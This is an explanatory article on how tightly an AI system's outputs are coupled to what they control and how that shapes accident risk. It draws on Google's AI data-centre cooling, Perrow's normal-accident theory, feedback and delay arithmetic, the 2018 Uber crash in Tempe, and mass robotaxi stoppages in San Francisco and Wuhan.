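# Coupling between an AI system's outputs and the components it controls, and its effect on accident risk

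## What coupling means and how it turns a fault into an accident

Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. Engineers apply the term to machines, and sociologists apply it to organisations. Slack is anything that can absorb a fault before it spreads, such as spare time, stock or equipment. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a fault in one part soon causes a fault in the next. In a loosely coupled system, people can contain the fault, delay it or work around it.

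The idea of coupling applies to AI systems because their output is a number, a text or a command, which has no effect on the world until it reaches something else. The harm from an error therefore depends on what the output is connected to. A badly wrong temperature forecast on an engineer's screen puzzles her for a minute, but the same forecast from the same software can overheat a hall of servers if it controls a pump.

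### Outputs, targets and the three routes between them

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, call whatever an AI output affects a target, and they note that one output usually has several targets in sequence. In their example, an AI system in a chemical plant produces a software signal, which causes a controller to send an electrical signal. The electrical signal drives an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical action, and the actuator moves a valve. The valve changes a rate of flow, which changes some quantity in a chemical reaction downstream.

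How dangerous the system looks depends on where along this chain the analyst stops. Williams and Yampolskiy imagine a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. An analyst who trusts the backup cooling would put the component's worst case at a lost day of production. One who assumes the backup could also fail would put it at the loss of the reactor core, and one who also doubts the containment building would put it at harm to millions of people nearby.

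An output can reach its targets by three routes. It can inform a person, who then decides what to do. This route has some slack, because people are slow and may disbelieve what the screen shows. The output can also travel over a data link into other software, as when a social media bot replies to users in real time. The link passes on whatever arrives unless somebody has programmed a check. Finally, the output can drive an actuator, which makes physical changes, some of them irreversible.

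### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres illustrate all three routes, because over a few years the company moved server cooling from the first route to the other two. Operators had long relied on rules and experience to run the pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Google began applying machine learning to cooling in about 2014, and researchers from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, later joined the work.

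*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the early version. The team trained neural networks on data from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks forecast the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommended actions would not push the plant outside its operating limits. On a live site, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 percent and the PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15 percent. With that reduction in overhead, a site with a PUE of 1.20 would go to 1.17.

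At this stage, operators vetted each of the AI's recommendations and carried it out by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators said the advice took too much effort and supervision to follow, and that they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

In the 2018 version, software in Google's cloud reads the sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software drops the combinations that break a safety constraint, picks the most efficient of the rest and sends it to the site. A local control system there checks the instruction against its own constraints and then operates the equipment. The output therefore crosses a data link before it reaches the actuators. MIT Technology Review's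 *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that "several" sites used this arrangement.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- The software estimates its own uncertainty and discards actions in which it has low confidence.
- Two layers of checks, one in the cloud and one on site, verify each action.
- Monitoring runs continuously, to catch violations of the safety constraints.
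- The cloud software and the physical plant stay in constant communication.
- A violation triggers an automatic switch to a neutral state.
- The switch is gradual, so that it does not itself jolt the plant.
- The older rules and heuristics remain in place as a backup.
- Operators can override the AI system or leave AI control at any time.

Direct control removed a person from the path, which also removed much of the delay. The list shows where Google put slack back. Google also narrowed the range of settings within which the software could look for savings, which Gamble and Gao describe as trading energy savings for safety. Savings relative to the site's historical performance started at 12 percent and reached about 30 percent after nine months. That is less than the advisory system's 40 percent, but the two figures use different measures (the later one is energy per ton of cooling), so the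 difference between them doesn't show exactly how much energy saving was given up for safety.

All of these numbers come from the developers. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the automatic switch or the human override was used, which is the figure someone studying accidents would most want.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial of a similar algorithm on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. For three months at each site, the AI system and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours of data after every handover, because the previous controller's effects lingered. The AI system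 used 9 percent less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

Here too the cycle was five minutes, and the software had to choose about a dozen settings within one minute of a new reading. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would show afterwards. It could guarantee that it met the action constraints, because checking them did not require a forecast. The sensor constraints did require one, and the software sometimes violated them, at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's. The constraints were also hard to write down. Luo and colleagues report that facility managers can recognise a bad situation when they see it but have rarely had to list every bad situation in advance. Some combinations of the listed constraints left the software with no permitted action.

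The trials also show that one AI system can be tightly coupled to one target and loosely coupled to another. A new setting for water flow takes effect within about five minutes. The order in which the chillers switch on and off can change only every few weeks, and its effects develop over weeks. Luo and colleagues did not let the AI system control the chiller order because its timescale was so different from those of the other decisions.

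The commercial significance of this is unclear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two building trials as field experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's own data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, in which software improves through reward for good results, until a public primary source establishes it. Luo and colleagues call their reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres, but the label makes no difference to coupling. The Uptime Institute, in *AI cooling optimization* (2026), warned that published savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may give operators little idea of what they would save themselves. Google's 2016 figure remains the industry's best-known benchmark. In *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, Google reports an average PUE of 1.09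 across its data centres in 2025, against 1.54 in an industry survey, but does not attribute any of this to AI control. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both DeepMind accounts, left in 2019 and co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control of cooling, according to DatacenterDynamics' *AI startup Phaidra raises 12 million for data center cooling control system*.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The published accounts of Google's system describe no accident. Most writers use the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory to explain how a connection can turn a small fault into a large one. Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, published it in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984), and restated it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001).

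Perrow starts from the observation that designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all fail at times, so designers add alarms, buffers and backups. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that the designers did not foresee and the operators were not trained for. The combination gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone understands what is happening, and part or all of the system fails. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. By "normal" he means that the possibility is built into the system, though such accidents may be very rare. He contrasts it with the far more common component failure accident, in which a part fails in a way that people could have foreseen and prevented.

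Two properties of a system, interactive complexity and coupling, can together turn a fault into an accident. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. Coupling determines how far the effects of these interactions spread. Perrow lists the features of each property alongside their opposites. His list for coupling is roughly as follows.

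| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
| The steps have a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods are available |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack is possible |
| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | Buffers and backups may turn up by luck |
| Substitutes are few, and designers planned them | Substitutes may turn up by luck |

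Complexity has its own list, with "linear" as the opposite.

| Complex | Linear |
|---|---|
| Parts sit close together | Parts stand apart |
| Common-mode connections, in which several parts depend on one shared part | Dedicated connections |
| Subsystems interconnect | Subsystems are separate |
| Substitution is limited | Substitution is easy |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls have several purposes and interact | Each control has one purpose |
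| Operators get indirect information | Operators get direct information |
| People understand the process poorly | People understand it well |

The two properties form the axes of a chart with four cells. Perrow placed about two dozen kinds of system in it by judgement rather than measurement, and critics later faulted him for this.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
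| **Loose** | Assembly line | University |

When a dam fails, everyone understands what has happened, but no one can keep the failure from bringing down other parts. An assembly line is about as easy to understand and far more forgiving, because a breakdown in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. A university has many unexpected interactions, some of them welcome, but it survives them because one lecturer can stand in for another and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Of these four systems, only a nuclear plant has both unexpected interactions and failures that spread quickly. Chemical plants belong in the same category, partly because they reuse waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, which connects stages that look separate on a diagram.

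Changes in rules or design can alter how tightly coupled or how linear a system is. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when rules on separation and narrow flight lanes put more room between aircraft. The jet engine is more linear than the earlier piston engine.

The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island. By Perrow's account, four failures coincided. Three had happened before and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and operators could have handled any one of them easily. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of water, which made matters worse. Designers had not foreseen that pockets of steam could make the instrument readings misleading, or that the zirconium in the core might react with water. Williams and Yampolskiy, also drawing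 on Perrow's work, add that two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, so the extra instruments increased the confusion. More than half of the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. He does not class Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger or the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the disasters most readers would think of, as true system accidents, because he finds large and avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers in each. Bhopal, where gas from a chemical plant killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, led him to extend the theory to conditions outside the plant. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became a disaster like Bhopal because the wind, the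 nearby population or the amount of warning was different, so the last link in the chain, from the release to its targets, was missing.

Perrow lists feedback loops and interconnected subsystems under complexity, and his list for coupling is almost entirely about time, order and slack. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Perrow but put dense connections and feedback loops under tight coupling. Their 2021 scheme for rating AI systems therefore counts as coupling some of what he would have counted as complexity. Two analysts using these different definitions could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about how tightly coupled it is.

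Tight coupling and complexity also require opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, because events follow quickly in a fixed order and only people at the top of the organisation can see the state of the whole system, while complexity requires local control, because only the people next to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to do both, and he saw no clear solution other than expensive redesign. He also found that risky systems tended to be too centralised, because designers and managers prefer central control. High reliability theory, a rival school, holds that some organisations manage to do both.

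Google's cooling system attempts a compromise. One optimiser in the cloud uses data from thousands of sensors at once, while the site keeps its own constraints and its operators can leave AI control. Perrow's dilemma raises doubt about whether those operators could still understand an unusual combination of faults after the software had made the decisions for months.

### Loop gain

Feedback affects accident risk. A feedback loop is a path by which a system's output changes the system's later input. The loop gain, g, is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop divided by its size before.

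Suppose that the fans in a server room speed up when the air gets warmer. Fans use power and the power ends up as heat, so part of the warmth comes back. Now let a fault hold the room one degree warmer than it should be, and let each degree of extra warmth return as g degrees on the next trip. After one trip the total is 1 + g, after two it is 1 + g + g², and so on. If g is between 0 and 1 the additions shrink and the total approaches a fixed value S. That value must equal the original degree plus whatever comes back, so S = 1 + gS, and therefore

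S = 1/(1 − g).

With a gain of 0.5, the loop doubles the disturbance. With 0.9 it multiplies it by 10, and with 0.99 by 100. At a gain of 1, every pass around the loop adds another full degree, so the total never settles. Above 1, each addition is larger than the one before. In a real room, something outside the loop eventually stops the heating, such as a breaker tripping or something melting, and that event may itself be the accident.

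When the gain is close to 1, a small error in measuring it causes a large error in the predicted disturbance. An engineer who measures a gain of 0.90 when the true value is 0.95 is off by about five percent, but she will see twice the disturbance she planned for. A loop with a gain this close to 1 can also seem harmless for a long time because the disturbances that reach it happen to be small.

Gain determines how far a disturbance grows, and how quickly it grows depends on the time each trip takes. At a gain of 0.9, a disturbance that will eventually reach 10 degrees has reached nearly 7 after ten trips. If each trip takes five minutes, people have 50 minutes to notice that growth. If each trip takes a hundredth of a second, they have a tenth of a second.

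### Two effects of delay

Delay gives people time to step in, which is the main reason loose coupling looks safe, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Williams and Yampolskiy say timely intervention also depends on whether operators can observe the relevant state of the system, how often and how closely they look, and whether they can correct a problem once they find it. An hour of delay is unlikely to help at a plant that someone checks once a day. These conditions also interfere with one another, because operators of highly automated systems pay less attention and gradually lose the skill they would need to intervene manually.

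The second effect is the opposite of the first, because delay makes feedback loops that correct errors, such as a thermostat's, less stable.

Let x(t) be the error at step t, say the number of degrees by which a room is too warm. A controller removes a fraction k of the error at each step:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t) = (1 − k) x(t).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error dies away when 1 − k is between −1 and 1, that is, when k is between 0 and 2. If k is below 1, the room approaches the right temperature from one side. If k is between 1 and 2, the room overshoots at every step, but by a smaller amount each time.

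Now let the controller act on a reading that is one step old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−1).

We can find when this settles by assuming that the error changes by a constant factor z at each step. Substitution gives z² − z + k = 0, and the error dies away only if both solutions for z are smaller than 1 in size. For positive k up to one quarter, both are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the error dies away. Above one quarter, they are complex numbers of equal size, so the error swings back and forth. Their product is k, so each has size √k, and the swings shrink only if k is below 1. One step of delay therefore halves the range of safe corrections, from 0–2 to 0–1.

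The table follows a room that starts 10 degrees too warm. In the delayed cases the previous reading was also 10.

| k | Delay | Error at successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6, 0.3 |
| 0.5 | one step | 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.3 |
| 1 | none | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | one step | 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 |
| 1.5 | none | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.3, 0.6, −0.3 |
| 1.5 | one step | 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.3 |

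At k = 1, the controller corrects the room's temperature in a single step if there is no delay. With a one-step delay, it makes the temperature oscillate indefinitely because it keeps cooling in response to heat that has already gone. With the same delay and k = 1.5, each swing is larger than the last. Longer delays lower the limit on k further, to about 0.62 for two steps and 0.45 for three.

An engineer with a slow loop can therefore correct more gently and accept longer-lasting errors, or she can shorten the delay. She also has to know that k will stay at the value she set. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault called bursting in early adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. Such a controller could behave well for a long time, start to oscillate, and then settle again. During the quiet period, its input carried too little information to determine its settings,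 so they drifted. The controller settled again because the oscillation supplied the missing information.

Both effects of delay occur in the newest data centres. A Phaidra press release (2026) on liquid cooling for AI chips describes clusters that go from idle to full power within seconds. The conventional controller responds to changes in coolant temperature, but the coolant warms slowly, so the correction comes three to five minutes late. The temperature overshoots, and the chips slow down to protect themselves. Operators therefore keep the coolant colder than necessary, which gives them a margin but wastes energy. Phaidra's AI agent instead reads the racks' power draw and acts before the coolant has fully warmed. The company says this cut the delay to under ten seconds and the overshoot by 75 to 80 percent. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, though the arithmetic also predicts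 that a shorter delay would reduce overshoot.

Phaidra then argues that because temperatures are steady, operators can safely run warmer water and use their chillers less, and it recommends that they do so. But the colder water provided slack, protecting the chips whatever the controller did. If the agent stops working in a hall that runs warmer water, the cooling loop again lags by several minutes, with less margin to cover the delay.

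## Driverless cars: a delayed brake command and shared remote staff

Operators of a cooling plant usually have several minutes to catch an error. In a car traveling at 45 miles per hour with a person in the road ahead, they may have a second or two. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a deliberate delay between its software and its brakes. In San Francisco in 2025, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had remote staff check some of its cars' decisions to move, and too many cars needed the check at once. Engineers had added both forms of slack as precautions.

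### The crash in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with experimental driving software, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame.

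The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, using radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It gave each object a label, such as vehicle, bicycle or "other". It then assigned most objects a likely goal, such as following a lane, and combined the goal with the object's past positions to predict a path. This design had two weaknesses. The software had no built-in goal of crossing the road for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although Uber used motorised dummies to train its human operators to expect jaywalkers. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's label changed.

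The sequence below comes from the car's own records, with speeds converted to metres per second.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (m/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 | Radar detects the woman; the software labels her a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 19.9 | Lidar detects her as a new object; label "other", predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 | 20.0 | Label changes to vehicle; still predicted to stay still |
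| 3.9 | 20.0 | Label unchanged; predicted to drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20.0 | Label switches several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | 19.9 | Label changes to bicycle; predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | 19.9 | Label unchanged; predicted to ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 19.6 | Label "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 19.3 | Label bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering round her is no longer possible, and the one-second pause begins |
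| 0.2 | 18.1 | The pause ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 17.4 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, most of them standing still or travelling alongside the car. It took 4.4 of the available 5.6 seconds to recognise an emergency.

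Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. Such manoeuvres can themselves cause crashes. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, though that count does not separate out the crashes that followed sudden braking.

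After the one-second delay, the software calculated whether it could still avoid a collision within its braking limits. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

That last rule matters as much as the pause. By the time the software recognised the emergency in Tempe, avoiding the woman required more braking than the limits allowed. If Uber had removed the pause and kept the rule, the car would have sounded the alert and begun its gentle slowdown a second earlier, but it would not have braked hard. The NTSB thought a brief suppression might be reasonable in an experimental system that was bound to produce false alarms. It objected more strongly to combining suppression with a ban on braking to soften an impact.

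### What a second of braking was worth

A car travelling at 19 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² for one second slows to 12 m/s. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, and (12/19)² is about 0.4, so that second of braking cuts the energy by about 60 percent.

Braking also delays the car's arrival. The car averages 15.5 m/s over that second, so it ends up 3.5 metres short of where it would otherwise have been. At 12 m/s, it needs another 0.3 seconds to cover that distance. A person at normal walking pace moves about 40 centimetres in that time, which could determine whether the car hits her.

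This calculation assumes that the brakes reach full strength immediately, but Uber's settings limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. After one second the car would have been braking at only 5 m/s² and would have slowed by 2.5 m/s. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which lets the brakes reach 7 m/s² in about a third of a second. The table compares these settings for a car that starts at 19 m/s.

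| Braking during the second | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Cut in impact energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0% |
| Builds up at 5 m/s³ | 16.5 | 25% |
| Builds up at 20 m/s³, to a maximum of 7 m/s² | 13.2 | 52% |
| 7 m/s² from the start | 12.0 | 60% |

The real car lost about 1.2 m/s during the one-second suppression because it was already slowing for a planned right turn. So the 60 percent is what an unrestricted brake command of that strength could have achieved. The jerk limit alone would have removed more than half of the benefit.

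### The Volvo's own brakes and the operator

The Volvo had left the factory with a separate emergency system, which warned the driver of a collision and then braked by itself. Uber's installation switched this system off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Switching off the factory system prevented these unwanted interactions but also removed a backup.

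Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. In 17 of them, the braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests car safety, repeated the situation on a track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped short of the dummy or slowed significantly.

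In the simulation, automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and would probably have saved the woman's life. Despite its poor tracking, Uber's software recognised the emergency almost as early, at 1.2 seconds, but it was not allowed to brake hard.

Uber relied on the operator to cover this gap. Video from inside the car showed that for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, she was looking at the lower part of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

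The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had done little to prevent such a failure. Operators become more complacent when the automation seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. In the autumn before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely checked the cameras that faced the operators, although their checks had caught 18 people breaking the phone rule in under a year. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

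The software also gave the operator no signal when the one-second pause began, so the only person who could have used that time did not know it had started. The alert came with 0.2 seconds left, too late for anyone to brake.

By Perrow's standard, the Tempe crash looks more like bad management than a system accident. Several safeguards failed together, as they did at Three Mile Island, but jaywalkers and bored operators were both foreseeable. Uber had prepared its staff for jaywalkers and had written rules to deal with operators' boredom.

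### When a pause before braking lowers the risk

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, and there are conditions in which its pause would have made the car safer. Let p be the share of emergency alarms that are real. Let D be the extra harm that waiting causes when the alarm is real, and F the harm that waiting prevents when it is false. The pause reduces expected harm if

(1 − p)F > pD, that is, if p < F/(F + D).

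If waiting during a real emergency does 100 times as much harm as braking for nothing, the pause is worthwhile only when fewer than about one alarm in 100 is real. If waiting does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to about one in 11. An early prototype that often detects phantom obstacles could fall below the threshold, but a later version with better perception could rise above it, and the pause would then do more harm than good. Engineers would have to keep measuring p, the share of alarms that are real, to know when to remove the pause.

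D also varies. A one-second pause does little harm when the obstacle is five seconds away, since the car can still stop, but in Tempe it used most of the 1.2 seconds that remained. D is also smaller if somebody uses the pause, for example a supervisor who has her foot over the brake and hears an alarm when the pause begins. The car could also have braked moderately at once and then harder when the sensors confirmed the hazard, which would have made braking for false alarms less violent and still reduced speed in a real emergency.

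In Tempe the pause raised the risk because the hazard was real, little time remained, and nobody used the second to act.

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later, with two people in each car again. By then it had phased out action suppression and allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It had also moved its radars to a different frequency, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and had worked with Volvo to decide which system took priority when both issued commands. The software also kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed.

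Uber reported no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking after these changes. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the original design, because by the time of the NTSB's report Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where false alarms and late responses do less damage than at 45 mph. Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with its newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. If the simulation is right, better tracking alone would have prevented the crash.

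### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Remote employees answer queries from the cars. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), they advise a car on the safest action but do not drive it, and the car then typically proceeds.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, and more than 2,500 in total, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

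Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, the company explained in its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars, and it said they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they also sent a burst of requests. These piled up and the replies came late, so some cars stood still on streets that were already jammed. When city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. Service resumed the next day.

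Waymo did not say in its account how many cars had stalled. At a state hearing in January, a company lawyer called that number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). At a city hearing in March, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes and more than 60 cars that somebody had to move by hand, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, on the same hearing, reported that cars had stopped in intersections in 63 cases, that Waymo had about 70 remote employees on duty at any given time for its entire fleet, and that the company admitted the system had been overwhelmed.

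The figures for the 1,600 stoppages and the 7,000 crossings measure different things, so dividing one by the other does not give a failure rate. A car could stop for two minutes in ordinary gridlock, or at a dark signal that it then crossed. The crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal. According to Waymo, the trouble came from a shortage of replies.

CBS News reported that the mobile network also failed and that the cars lost contact with the company, which Waymo's account does not mention. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the broadcaster that the cars could have pulled over without a connection but that regulators required them to have one. The backlog of requests and the lost connections may both have happened, in different parts of the city. Reserve staff would help with the backlog but could do nothing for a car that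 had lost its signal.

The stalled cars also took up time for the city's emergency services. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police had to help clear Waymo cars from at least four intersections and that Waymo kept one of her staff on hold for nearly an hour, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Fast Company later reviewed hundreds of pages of public documents. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of that review, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line in total, on a day when emergency calls rose by 40 percent. The summary also mentions that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

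### How shared staff and a shared grid couple cars

The Waymo cars affected one another because they relied on the same remote staff. Errors can also spread through direct links between software agents, but no such link was involved here, and no car sent another a command to stop.

A small calculation shows how this works. Take a fleet of 2,500 cars and a remote staff of 70, which are roughly Waymo's numbers, and assume that each request occupies one person for one minute. On a normal day, let each car have a 2 percent chance of needing help in any given minute. On average, 50 cars will ask. If they ask independently of one another, the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is

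√(2,500 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 7.

Seventy employees is almost three standard deviations above the average number needed at once, so the company will rarely have too few in any given minute. It has enough staff on most days.

Now suppose that a power cut turns off the traffic signals around 300 of the cars, and each of these cars has a 40 percent chance of needing help in a given minute. They make 120 requests in the first minute and the other 2,200 cars make 44, for a total of 164. The staff can answer 70, so 94 cars are waiting after one minute. More requests arrive before the staff have cleared those, and the queue keeps growing until most of the affected cars are in it. The percentages are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Sharing staff saves money because cars usually need help at different times, but in a power cut many need it at once.

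The coupling also affects cars that have no problem with traffic lights. Unless Waymo reserves some employees for each city, a car in Phoenix that requests help for an unrelated reason joins the same queue, behind cars from San Francisco. On an ordinary day, nothing would reveal this connection because cars in neither city would have to wait.

In Perrow's terms, the staff that all the cars shared were a common-mode connection, and so was the electricity grid. The grid ran the traffic lights, so the power cut left cars needing help from the staff. If CBS News is right about the mobile network, the power cut also broke the cars' link to the staff.

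The streets connected the cars in a third way. A stopped car blocks the vehicles behind it, and some of those were also Waymos. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car as a separate case. A blocked car may also need help, and its request lengthens the queue of requests that caused the first car to stop.

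The power cut and the stalled cars also formed a small feedback loop. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's governing board, told KQED that stalled Waymos had hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the burning substation, according to SFist. One fire crew lost a few minutes, according to GSMinfo's summary, in a power cut that lasted more than 24 hours for some residents, so the loop's gain was tiny. Mayor Daniel Lurie and others were concerned about an earthquake or a large fire, when many more crews would need clear roads at the same time.

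Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. A test of a single car would not have revealed the problem, because one Waymo at one dark signal would have requested help, received a quick answer and driven on. A realistic test would have needed many cars requesting help at once.

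### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote staff for such failures. In the calculation above, that would more than double the number of people on duty for an event that may happen once in several years. Companies could keep trained people on call instead, but those people would need time to start work, and the queue grows within minutes.

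Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. It said it was sending the whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross intersections more decisively when the traffic signals are out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate with the city and update its training for police and firefighters, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained.

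The update tightens the coupling between a car's perception and its movement by removing a human check. It also loosens the coupling between cars, because they compete less for staff. This is probably a good trade, given that the cars crossed thousands of dark signals that day. But the cars all share the update, so if the software handles a certain kind of intersection incorrectly during a power cut, every car will have the same fault, and fewer people will be checking.

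The changes did not end the stoppages. Several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes during the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people were on the waterfront, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Some reportedly ran out of battery power, and some removals took three to four hours because tow trucks could not get through the traffic. The cause was different this time, since the traffic lights were working, and the update was not designed for crowds. It also did not address the general problem that one event can cause the same difficulty for many cars.

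Lurie then asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, adapt their service in real time during emergencies and share live data with the city. He also wanted them to prove through testing that their cars can handle large public events, which is the requirement closest to testing the fleet as a whole. Later in July, a member of Congress announced a federal bill that would require better communication with emergency services, as The Voice (2026) reported. After the power cut, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had said it was writing rules for remote drivers.

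### The mass stoppage in Wuhan

A similar stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Police said that nobody was hurt and blamed a "system failure", with the cause still under investigation. Wuhan had more than 1,000 of these cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so roughly a tenth of the local fleet stopped.

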